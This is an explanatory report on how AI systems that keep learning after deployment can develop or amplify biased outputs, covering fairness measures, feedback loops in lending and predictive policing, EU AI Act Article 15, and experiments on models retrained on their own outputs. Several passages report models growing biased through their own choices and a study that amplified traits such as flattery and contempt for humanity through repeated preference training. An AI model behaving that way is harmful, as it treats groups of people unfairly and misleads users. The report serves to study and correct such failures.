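# Detecting and correcting biased outputs in AI systems that keep learning after deployment

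## What self-learning systems are, and why biased outputs count as a reliability fault

A self-learning system is a deployed AI system whose behaviour changes because it trains or updates on data it gathers in use. Credit-scoring models, recommendation engines and chat assistants can all work this way. Continued learning is useful because borrowers, prices and habits change, and a model trained only on old records gradually becomes less accurate. But each update can also unintentionally change how the system treats different groups, and biased outputs can later return as training data, which engineers call a feedback loop.

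An output is biased if it systematically treats one group worse than another by a stated measure, without a justification that the operator accepted in advance. Researchers and auditors have mostly looked for bias once, before release. But a system that keeps learning can become biased at any time while it runs, so it makes more sense to treat bias as a reliability fault, like downtime or a rising error rate.

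### Four ways to keep learning

The simplest case is a frozen model. Its developers train it, fix its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output for each input) and put it into service. Apart from any deliberate randomness, it will give the same output for the same input next year as it does today.

In scheduled retraining, the operator periodically trains a new model on recent records and replaces the old one with it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a typical case in which a personnel department periodically retrains its screening model on the latest twelve months of job applications, and performance may shift slightly across demographic groups as a side effect. The model doesn't change between retrainings, so staff can test a fixed version before they release it.

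A system that updates after each case offers no such pause. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe this as online learning, in which a model works through a sequence of data and continuously adjusts its parameters. In the simplest version the rule is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇ℓ(θ(t); x(t), y(t))

where θ(t) stands for the parameters at step t, x(t) and y(t) for the latest case and its outcome, ℓ for the size of the error on that case, and η for how far a single case may move the model. A large η lets the model follow the world quickly. It also lets a short run of unrepresentative cases pull it off course.

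Some systems learn from users' preferences. The developer of a chat assistant may collect ratings, or ask people which of two answers they prefer, and then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. People may approve of answers that are incorrect, and the feedback comes only from those who respond. If one group supplies 80% of the ratings and every rating has equal weight, that group's preferences will dominate the update.

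Stored memory can change a system's outputs without changing the model's parameters. The system saves notes on earlier conversations or cases in a database. When a new request arrives, it looks up the relevant notes and adds them to the model's input. For example, an assistant for loan officers that keeps notes on past refusals could give an application a different answer in June than it would have given in January, even though the model file is identical. Rollback (returning the service to an earlier version of the model) would not undo this, because the notes would still be in the database.

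It is debatable whether memory of this kind is "learning" in a strict sense, but EU law uses broad wording. The EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that governs AI systems in the European Union, allows for systems that show "adaptiveness". *Recital 12*, an explanatory note to the Act, ties that word to "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". This wording refers to the whole system, and Nolte and colleagues count databases among a system's components alongside the model, so memory is hard to exclude on that reading.

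A frozen model's results can still change when its inputs do. In an example from Nolte and colleagues, a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, which may feed the existing model images in a format that was absent from its training data. CERRE describes a subtler case, in which one vendor's system rates the risk of surgery and another vendor's system uses that rating to set alarm thresholds for patients on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients and improves its accuracy for the elderly. The ward system may now be working outside the range for which its own vendor validated it, even though nobody has changed it. So a frozen model also needs monitoring, although its own behaviour stays fixed.

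### An invented lender

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Its model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and the lender approves applicants whose estimate is above a cut-off. It approves 4,800 people in group A (60%) and 1,140 in group B (57%). Every month, the lender retrains the model on the loans it granted.

The fairness gap is the difference between the two groups in a chosen measure. For the approval rate, it is 3 percentage points. If group B had the same approval rate as group A, 60 more of its members would get a loan each month, or 720 a year. Whether this gap amounts to a biased output depends on the measure the lender has adopted, its tolerance (the largest gap the requirement allows) and any justification it accepted beforehand.

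The lender can check its predictions only on the loans it granted. An outcome label is the later fact that shows whether a prediction was right, in this case whether the borrower repaid. The lender can eventually get a label for each of the 5,940 loans it grants per month, but not for the 4,060 applications it refuses, so its data don't show when it has refused someone who would have repaid. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes exist only for the cases that the system decided one way.

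### Five measures of fairness

Each measure below compares the groups using a different set of people. G is the applicant's group, D = 1 means the applicant is approved, Y = 1 means the applicant repays or would repay, and S is the model's estimate of the chance of repayment. P(… | …) is the probability of what comes before the bar among people who meet the conditions after it.

Demographic parity compares approval rates and nothing else:

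P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

For the lender: the same share of each group gets a loan, a condition it currently misses by 3 points.

Conditional statistical parity makes the comparison among applicants who are alike in some factor L that the lender may legitimately take into account, such as income:

P(D = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(D = 1 | L = l, G = B), for every value l

For the lender: two applicants in the same income band have the same chance of approval, whichever group they belong to.

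Demographic parity and conditional statistical parity can give different results for the same month. Suppose the lender approves 75% of applicants in an upper income band and 45% in a lower one, regardless of group, and that half of group A but only 40% of group B falls in the upper band. The approval rates are then exactly 60% for group A and 57% for group B. Demographic parity shows a gap of 3 points, while conditional statistical parity shows none because both groups have the same approval rate within each band. Someone has to decide whether income is an acceptable reason for the difference, since no formula can settle that.

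Equal opportunity looks only at applicants who would repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

For the lender: good borrowers are equally likely to get a loan in both groups.

Equalised odds adds the same condition for applicants who would default:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

For the lender: good borrowers have equal chances across the groups, and so do bad ones.

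Calibration concerns the score rather than the decision:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

For the lender: among applicants with a score of 0.9, nine in ten repay, in group A and in group B alike.

The measures also require different data. The lender can compute demographic parity on the day it makes its decisions. Equal opportunity and equalised odds require Y for every applicant, including the 4,060 it turned away, so the lender cannot compute them directly from its own files. It can check calibration after the loans mature, but only for scores above the cut-off.

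It also cannot simply adopt all five measures. In *It's complicated*, a study of fairness and the AI Act, Meding (2025) notes that some fairness metrics are mathematically incompatible, so no system can satisfy them together. This allows what the literature calls fairness hacking, in which a firm computes several metrics and reports the one that makes it look best. The remedy is to choose among the measures before seeing the results.

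### Why one test before release is not enough

Reliability means performing as required over time. A payment service that answers nearly every request in March but fails one in ten in April is unreliable, however well it did in testing. If the lender's requirements set a limit on the fairness gap, a month in which the gap exceeds that limit is also a reliability failure.

Ordinary monitoring also tends to miss this failure. If retraining a lender's model cuts group B's approval rate from 57% to 47% while group A's stays at 60%, the fairness gap grows from 3 points to 13. But if group B makes up a fifth of applicants, the overall approval rate, which is the figure most managers see, falls only from 59.4% to 57.4%. That drop could be mistaken for normal monthly variation.

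Testing the original model more thoroughly would not have helped, since the fault arrived with a later one. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, put the general point in mathematical form. Researchers have usually studied fairness as a static property, which they evaluate once over a fixed dataset. The three authors replace the dataset with a sequence of coin tosses in which the coin may change at every step. At step t the coin has a probability p(t) of landing heads, and the toss gives x(t), which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For a lender, heads might stand for an approval. There are then several quantities one might care about:

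- the average outcome so far, (1/t) Σ x(i)
- the average probability so far, (1/t) Σ p(i)
- the current probability, p(t)

If the coin never changes, enough tosses will reveal p, and whatever is true of p today will be true tomorrow. A one-time test relies on this, and it holds for a frozen model with a stable stream of applicants.

If the coin can change in any way, no monitor can give a trustworthy estimate of its long-run average without some assumption about how it changes. Cano and colleagues compare a coin that lands tails through step k and heads afterwards with a coin that always lands tails. The two records are identical through step k, so no monitor can distinguish the coins by then. A release test of a self-learning system has the same limit because its record ends before later updates occur. It supports claims about the version tested, but claims about later versions rest on an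 assumption about those updates.

Anyone who sees the outcomes can always compute the average so far, with no assumptions, by keeping a running total. But this average responds slowly. Cano and colleagues show that the toss at step t can move it by at most 1/t. Suppose the lender's gap stays at 3 points for eleven months and reaches 13 in the twelfth. The gap over the whole year is then about 3.8 points, so an annual report would look fine even though the model had become much harsher on group B. Applicants in the twelfth month care about p(t), which the lender can estimate only from recent decisions.

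Calling bias a reliability fault can make it sound like a technical glitch. Reliability work can keep a system within a requirement, but it cannot establish that the requirement is just. A lender that unjustly refuses group B at the same rate every month is consistent, so a reliability engineer would find nothing to fix. No amount of monitoring will correct a badly chosen measure or tolerance.

### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

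European law also treats the problem as one of reliability, or something close to it. The EU AI Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity applies to high-risk systems, the Act's category for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of all three qualities and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this.

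The third part of paragraph 4 covers systems that continue to learn after release. Their providers must eliminate the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will influence a system's later inputs, or at least reduce that risk "as far as possible". They must also address any such feedback loop with appropriate mitigation measures. The provider is the firm that develops the system and puts it into service, so a lender that builds its own model has these duties.

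The Act's placement of biased outputs under robustness is a little odd from a researcher's point of view. Nolte and colleagues observe that work on biased outputs belongs mostly to the fairness literature, which has a different research community from robustness. But the placement fits how the Act treats accuracy elsewhere. On their reading of its documentation rules, providers should measure accuracy both overall and for each of the specific groups on which they intend the system to be used.

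Article 15(4) is also the only provision in the Act that deals directly with biased outputs. Meding contrasts it with Article 10, which requires providers to examine training, validation and testing data for bias. The rule on outputs covers only systems that keep learning, and Meding finds no clear reason for this uneven coverage. As a result, the lender may have a duty because it retrains its model monthly, while a competitor with a frozen model does not.

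The feedback-loop rule may cover the lender's model, but the boundary is not sharp. Nolte and colleagues take the rule to apply specifically to online learning, and the lender's model does not update after each case. The article's wording is broader, since a system that retrains every month on its own decisions does continue to learn in the everyday sense. An automatic pipeline fits that wording better than a team that rebuilds the model by hand once a year. The lender would be unwise to rely much on this distinction, because Nolte and colleagues add that feedback loops can also reduce the accuracy of models that never update, so paragraph 1 may require providers to address them anyway.

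Retraining also raises the question of whether each new version counts as a new product that needs a fresh conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements). The European Commission's *Recital 128* answers this in part, stating that changes from continued learning should not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the original assessment. CERRE therefore treats the original assessment as the reference point, but considers routine retraining that shifts results between groups a grey area. This gives the lender a reason to write down before release how far retraining may move the fairness gap.

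### What the article leaves open

The Act does not define bias, so Meding uses a 2021 European Commission description, "systematic and repeatable errors in a computer system that create unfair outcomes", which leaves "unfair" undefined. Article 15 does not specify any of the five measures above, how much bias is tolerable, how often a provider should check for it, or how quickly the provider should respond.

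The phrase "as far as possible" does not require zero risk. Nolte and colleagues read the robustness requirement together with the Act's rules on risk management, which allow some residual risk and take account of the state of the art. They also point out that the Act does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent". One definition of consistency they discuss is low variance in a metric over time. This would not be enough on its own for bias, because a fairness gap that stays at 13 points has zero variance.

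Technical standards should fill in such details, and a provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. But the standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, by that update. The standard that matters most here, prEN 18283 on managing bias in AI systems, was still listed as in development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. For now the lender has to choose its own numbers and be ready to defend them.

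### When the duty applies

Article 15 does not yet apply to anyone. The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them, citing delays in standards and in setting up national authorities. It also added Article 4a, on the use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

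| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are, or are safety components of, the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date applies to the lender. Point 5(b) of the list, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, except those used to detect fraud.

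Under the amended Article 111(2), in the official text on EUR-Lex, the Act's high-risk rules apply to systems already in service on the relevant date only if their design changes significantly from then on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Neither the article nor its explanatory recital mentions retraining. A lender that launches a system in 2027 and retrains it every month could argue that retraining changed the system's parameters but not its design. A regulator might disagree, particularly if the model by then treated group B quite differently.

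The lender still cannot legally discriminate during the delay. Meding points to older EU directives on racial equality and on equal treatment in goods and services, which already govern dealings between private parties, whether or not a model keeps learning.

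## How a system's own outputs can create or worsen bias

A self-learning system can become biased even when every record it learns from is accurate. Its decisions may determine what gets recorded, as when a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved. Its outputs may also enter the data directly, as when a language model trains on text that an earlier version wrote. People often handle the system's outputs before those outputs affect its data, but they don't reliably correct the bias.

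### Patrols that follow their own discoveries

Predictive policing is a clear example of how decisions can distort records. The software uses past crime records to direct officers to particular places, and what they find there is added to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as drawing coloured balls from an urn, a standard tool in probability theory for processes in which a result makes similar results more likely.

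Their simplest version has one officer and two districts, which we can call North and South. Each ball stands for one recorded crime and has its district's colour. Every day:

1. The officer draws a ball at random and patrols the district of that colour.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that district's true crime rate.
3. If there is a discovery, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Otherwise only the original ball goes back.

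This model assumes favorable conditions for police work. The officer is equally good at finding crime in both districts, so the records contain no prejudice. The only flaw is that a district's ball count can't increase on a day when nobody patrols there.

Suppose first that both districts have the same crime rate. The patrols should then split evenly, but the urn settles on a random split whose odds depend only on the balls it started with. If it started with one ball of each colour, a final split near 90:10 is as likely as one near 50:50. More data won't fix this, because the district with fewer patrols also produces fewer records.

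Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in North and 11% in South. If patrols should be proportional to crime, North's fair share is 10/21, or 47.6%. Let x be North's current share of the balls. The chance that the next new ball belongs to North is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

When x is 50%, the formula gives 47.6%, which happens to be the right answer. But the new balls pull x down towards 47.6%, where the formula gives 45.2%. When x is 30%, it gives 28.0%. The result is below x for every share between 0 and 100%, so North's share keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn will eventually send all patrols to South, although South has only one percentage point more crime.

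The drift can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, a rough calculation of the average path puts North's share at about 45% after 42 years of daily patrols. The drift is slow because old balls are never removed, so each new one changes the proportions less. A system that discards old records drifts faster. In a simulation with data from Oakland, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. The two districts with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls, and estimates of drug use implied that the district with 609 should get 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share rose to 100%.

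Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities used, and retrained it each day on the previous 180 days of records. Its allocations varied widely from run to run. They did not converge on one district, but they did not settle at the right split either.

### Why reports from the public weaken the effect without removing it

Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports can add balls for both districts every day. Let w be the weight that the software puts on reports, with 1 − w on discoveries. If reports also arrive at the true crime rates, North's long-run share x is the solution between 0 and 1 of

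0.01(1 − w)x² − [0.01(1 − w) + 0.21w]x + 0.10w = 0

where 0.01 is the difference between the two crime rates and 0.21 is their sum. When w is zero, both 0 and 1 solve the equation, and the urn goes to 0.

| Weight on public reports | North's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% (the fair share) |

Even a small stream of independent reports prevents a complete runaway, but North gets its fair share of patrols only if the software ignores altogether the crimes that patrols discover. The error is larger when crime rates differ more, which is when the software would be most useful. For the two Oakland districts, weighting reports and discoveries equally would give the busier one about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%.

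These figures hold only if reported crime matches actual crime, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If people in South report a larger share of the crimes they see, the reports will add bias.

### The same trap for a lender

Ensign and colleagues include loans among the decisions with this structure, because a lender learns whether someone repays only after approving them. Suppose 100 self-employed people from group B apply each month, 90% of them would repay, and the lender approves anyone with an estimated repayment chance of at least 85%. A few unlucky defaults among the early borrowers lower the model's estimate for this group to 80%, so the lender refuses all later applicants from it. The lender then gets no new repayment records for the group, and the estimate stays at 80%.

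If chance had raised the estimate to 97% instead, the lender would have kept lending, and the defaults would have brought it back towards 90%. Selective labels therefore allow overestimates to be corrected but leave underestimates in place. Small groups are more exposed because a few defaults change their estimates more. A real model also learns from similar applicants in other groups, which may reduce the effect.

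Language models can also develop bias through their own earlier choices. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which models assigned tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ from one another. The models still developed biases about the groups and divided the tasks less fairly than human participants did. Newer and larger models did worse. The paper attributes this to too little exploration, because a model that settles early on what seems to work never gathers the evidence that would change its choice.

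### When outputs become training labels

Some systems learn from labels that an earlier version produced, rather than from facts such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. That version's mistakes can then enter the data as if they were facts. The main example in *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) is photo tagging. Some users tag their photos by hand and others accept a model's tags. The developer later collects all the tagged photos and trains the next model on them.

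In each round, the data grow by m examples with human labels and k examples with model labels. Taori and Hashimoto follow one bias statistic, such as the share of cooking photos with a female label. They call a training method consistently calibrated, with error δ, if on average its models' outputs differ from their training data by no more than δ on that statistic. This concerns overall shares of outputs, so it is a separate property from the calibration of credit scores. If δ does not grow as the dataset does, the bias of the outputs never moves away from the original human level by more than

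((m + k) / m) × δ

however many rounds follow.

The error reaches this limit when the human labels offset the error that the model adds. Suppose each round adds 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels, and each model overstates the female share by 2 points more than its training data does. Once the data overstate the share by 8 points, the model overstates it by 10. Four-fifths of the next batch comes from the model, so that batch also overstates the share by 8 points, and the error stops growing. The model's error is then five times its original size. It would level off at 4 points with equal numbers of human and model labels, and would keep growing with no human labels.

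The size of δ depends partly on how the system turns probabilities into outputs. Taori and Hashimoto imagine a dataset of photos of female health workers, with twice as many nurses as doctors and nothing in the photos to show which is which. A model that always picks the most likely label will label everyone a nurse. If 3,000 photos labeled this way are added to 3,000 labeled by humans, the share labeled as nurses rises from 67% to 83%, and adding another 3,000 raises it to 89%. A model that samples from its probabilities will label a random two-thirds of the new photos as nurses, so the share stays at about 67%.

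On these photos, the most likely label is right two times in three, but a sampled label is right only five times in nine. Sampling can also give different answers to identical cases. That may be fine for photo tags, but a lender would struggle to defend it to an applicant it refused.

The experiments mostly fit the theory. In one photo dataset, about 70% of the images of certain activities had a female label, but the first model gave that label to 90%. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models supplied four-fifths of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. Male labels also became more common for activities with a male majority, so an average over all the photos could have hidden both changes.

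A classifier of animal and vehicle photos was much steadier. Half of its images showed dogs, and over 90 rounds the share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 points, even though models supplied four-fifths of the new labels. Accuracy improved by 1.6 points over the same period, so a team that monitored only accuracy would have missed the shift. This classifier always picked the most likely label, but classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly can behave like samplers across a set of hard cases, because their errors roughly follow the mix of labels in the data.

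With text, amplification exceeded the theoretical limit in one case. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2, an early language model, on a mix of human and model writing and counted quotation marks as a simple sign of repetition. With a method close to sampling, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the limit. They had estimated δ from the first model alone, and later beam-search models may make larger errors. Amplification can also be beneficial. Toxic outputs under beam search fell from 14.5% to 11.5% because the first model was already less toxic than its training data.

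The theorem assumes that the system's outputs don't affect which new cases arrive. This is reasonable for holiday photos, but much less so for a lender, whose decisions determine which outcomes it can learn from.

### A language model that trains on its own biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested what happens to bias when a language model repeatedly trains on its own writing. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with about half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then went through five rounds of writing new biographies and training on them, with each round continuing from the model the previous round had produced. In the "seeded" version, the model continued from the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography. In the "few-shot" version,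 it wrote a whole biography after reading three real ones.

To measure bias, the researchers gave the model real biographies that it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the person's actual profession and one alternative. For each profession, they compared how often the model was right about men and about women, which is the comparison used in the equal opportunity criterion of fairness. The overall gap is the root mean square of the 28 differences, so large differences count for more.

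The table gives this gap in percentage points, followed by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last column shows a control in which the model trained repeatedly on the human biographies and never on biographies it had generated.

| Round | Seeded: gap / MMLU | Few-shot: gap / MMLU | Human text only: gap / MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 / 42.1 | 13.18 / 42.1 | 13.18 / 42.1 |
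| 1 | 15.84 / 42.0 | 16.36 / 40.6 | 12.57 / 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.37 / 39.5 | 18.82 / 38.8 | 11.31 / 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.90 / 35.5 | 15.64 / 29.2 | 12.44 / 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.37 / 33.8 | 13.93 / 26.9 | 12.57 / 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.38 / 32.1 | 13.45 / 24.6 | – |

In the seeded version, the gap rose from 13.18 to 20.37 by round four. Over the same rounds, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.07 to 11.47. This is weak evidence that the model was working well, because Proskurina and colleagues computed perplexity on each round's own training data, and a model predicts text it wrote more easily than other text.

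Many of the errors followed stereotypes. When the alternative was "paralegal", the model recognised female attorneys 49 points less often than male ones by round five, up from 21 points at the start. When the alternative was "physician", it recognised male nurses 43 points less often than female ones, up from 9 points.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. Round one of the seeded version supports this, since the gap grew by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely moved. But the gap grew most in round four, after the score had already fallen by more than six points. The control, which used human text, is more persuasive. After four rounds its MMLU score was about as low as the seeded version's, so repeated training probably explains most of the lost knowledge. Its gap stayed between 11 and 13 points, so the model's own writing is the likelier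 cause of the gap's growth in the seeded version.

The few-shot gap peaked at 18.82 and fell to 13.45 by round five, but this was hardly a recovery, because the model had also become less accurate. Its MMLU score had fallen to about chance level for four-option questions, and its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. More guessing would narrow the gap, since a model that guesses treats men and women alike. The average also hid opposite changes in individual professions. The gap for attorneys almost disappeared, while the gap for nurses grew from 9 to 29 points and the gap for teachers from under 1 to 25.

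Proskurina and colleagues also ran versions in which every round restarted from the same earlier model and only the newly written biographies carried over. The gap still grew, to 17.92 with seeded text and 18.90 with few-shot text, and the final few-shot gap was larger than under recursive training. The experiments used one small model and one dataset, with no error bars, so the general direction is more reliable than any single figure.

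### Evidence that repeated training often changes little

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found much less amplification. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They gave language models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and then trained each successive model on its predecessor's outputs. Another language model scored each trait out of 100. A run counted as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth cycle or later.

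When the models trained on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials met that threshold. In most of the others, the trait persisted or faded. Training on chat answers gave similar results, and small changes could eliminate the growth in the exceptions. Superstitious optimism grew in a run with 24 starting examples, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues repeated one of the successful runs ten times, changing only the random choices made after the trait was in place, and the trait did not grow in any of the repeats.

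Preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely, gave a different result. In their main setup, Roe and colleagues marked the latest model's answer as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, to imitate users who keep liking the newest version. When each round continued from the previous model, the traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, and the answers often stayed coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the initial model, although one combination of settings still produced some growth, which stopped after the second cycle.

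Their explanation is that imitation copies a fixed target and usually loses a little each time, while preference training of this kind pushes the model towards its recent version and away from the original. These pushes add up if each round builds on the last.

These results conflict with the fairness collapse experiment less than they seem to. Roe and colleagues studied personas and beliefs, and did not measure gaps between groups. A gap can widen without any overall tendency becoming stronger if the model stops producing unusual cases, such as male nurses. Researchers know that models trained on model-written text tend to lose rare cases, which would explain the pattern, though neither experiment tested this directly. The 15-point threshold can also miss changes that matter for fairness. In the earlier example, group B lost 200 loans a month when the lender's gap grew from 3 to 13 points,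 but that 10-point rise would have fallen below the threshold.

The two experiments also suggest that a restart can discard changes that have built up in the model's parameters, but not a bias already in the training data. Discarding those changes was mostly enough to stop preference training from running away.

### Loops that run through people

Many organisations rely on a human reviewer to catch biased outputs. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites survey data in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools say they never reject an applicant without human review. This safeguard works only if reviewers disagree with the system when it is wrong.

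Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how biased AI recommendations affected the hiring choices of 528 people. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose candidates for 16 jobs from among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. They picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the simulated AI moderately favoured either white or non-white candidates, participants did too. When the preference was severe, they resisted only slightly and chose the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time, as HCAMag reports.

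A biased system may also influence people's judgements beyond a single decision. In experiments with 1,401 participants, Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that interacting with biased AI made people's own judgements more biased. The effect was larger than in interactions between people. They attribute the difference both to AI systems' tendency to amplify bias and to how people perceive AI.

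Neither study returned people's choices to a model as training data. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that this step completes a feedback loop, because biased decisions produce biased outcomes, which then enter the text and feedback used to train the next model. The argument is plausible, but the paper is a commentary and does not measure the whole loop.

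Human review can also make data look more independent of the model than they are. In the earlier example, with 1,000 human and 4,000 model labels per round, Taori and Hashimoto's limit was five times the original error. If reviewers simply accept the model's suggestion in 900 of the 1,000 human cases, only 100 labels are independent, and the limit rises to 50 times the original error. An original error of 2 points then gives a limit of 100 points, which offers no protection. A loan officer who routinely approves what the model recommends creates the same problem, because the file will record a human decision.

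People also shape the data when they choose between outputs. Suppose a chat assistant shows two answers at a time, half of its answers are in style X, and users who see one of each style choose X 60% of the time. If the next model trains only on the chosen answers, the share of X rises to 55%, and over the next four rounds to 60%, 65%, 69% and 74%. If the larger group of users prefers X, the smaller group gets less and less of what it wants.

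Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add that users' tastes may drift towards whatever the model shows them. They prove that if the model trains only on outputs that users picked, an output with a large enough early lead will eventually take over completely. Outside data can prevent this. In the example, if half of each round's training data came from a fixed set split equally between the two styles, X would settle at about 55%. Wei and colleagues prove more generally that, with enough outside data, the system settles at the same stable result wherever it starts.

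Models that train on one another's outputs are harder to steer. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that enough real data can stabilise such a group too. But if one model's developer adds more human-selected outputs, that model or another in the group may suit its users less well.

### When to expect amplification

Amplification is not inevitable, and several features of a system make it more likely. The invented lender has some of them.

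| Feature | The lender |
|---|---|
| Decisions determine which outcomes the operator can see | Yes. Its outcome labels are selective. |
| Few new records are independent of the system | Partly. Repayments are facts, but they all come from applicants it approved. |
| The system always acts on its best guess | Yes. It applies a strict cut-off. |
| Each update continues from the last model and rewards similarity to it | No, as long as it trains each model afresh on repayments. A chat assistant that learns from ratings may well have this feature. |
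| The system forgets old records quickly | This depends on how many months of loans it keeps for training. |

How much a model amplifies bias also depends on how easily it can recognise someone's group. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on how training shapes AI systems, cites work by Hall and colleagues in which amplification occurred mainly when group membership was easier to recognise than the category the model had to predict. This may often be the case in credit decisions, because an address or a work history can reveal a lot about an applicant's background, while repayment over several years is hard to predict.

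The lender should therefore worry most about group B's applicants near the cut-off. If the model underestimates their chance of repaying, it will refuse them, and later repayment records will contain little to correct the mistake. The lender cannot work out from the features alone whether this will widen a gap of 3 points to 4 or to 13. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* notes a lack of studies that trace imbalances in training data through the full pipeline to biases in finished models, so the lender will have to measure the gap as its model changes.

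## Setting a limit on bias that can be tested

Nobody can test the rule "the system must not be biased". It leaves open who might be harmed, how to measure the harm and how large a difference is too large. Two engineers could look at the lender's 3-point gap and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. A testable requirement has six parts, and the lender's might look like this:

| Part | The lender's requirement |
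|---|---|
| Harm | People who would repay a loan are less likely to get one if they belong to a particular group. |
| Groups | A and B, plus a short list of subgroups named in advance |
| Measure | The difference in approval rate, over all completed applications |
| Tolerance | 5 percentage points in either direction |
| Time window | Each calendar month, and the latest three months together |
| Action on breach | A named manager suspends model updates, looks for the cause and decides whether to roll back. |

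Similarly, Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", though the Act doesn't explain these terms (Deman, 2026, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*). Cano and colleagues express such a requirement mathematically, with a target interval for the measure, a time horizon and a permitted probability of error. The permitted probability of error is easy to forget, and it matters a great deal for small groups.

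The tolerance is easier to discuss as a number of people. Group B has 2,000 applicants a month, so a tolerance of five percentage points is 100 people a month. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) advise consulting stakeholders and subject experts to set the tolerance in advance.

A tolerance can also be a ratio. The four-fifths rule from US employment law treats a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the rule as a general convention in fairness research. If the lender approves 60% of group A, it can approve as few as 48% of group B and still pass. That is a gap of 12 points, so the lender's 5-point limit is much stricter at these rates. But if the lender tightened its standards and approved only 10% of group A, it could approve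 5% of group B and still meet the 5-point limit, even though group B's members would be half as likely to get a loan. A lender whose approval rate might fall that far should set both kinds of limit.

### Choosing a measure by the harm

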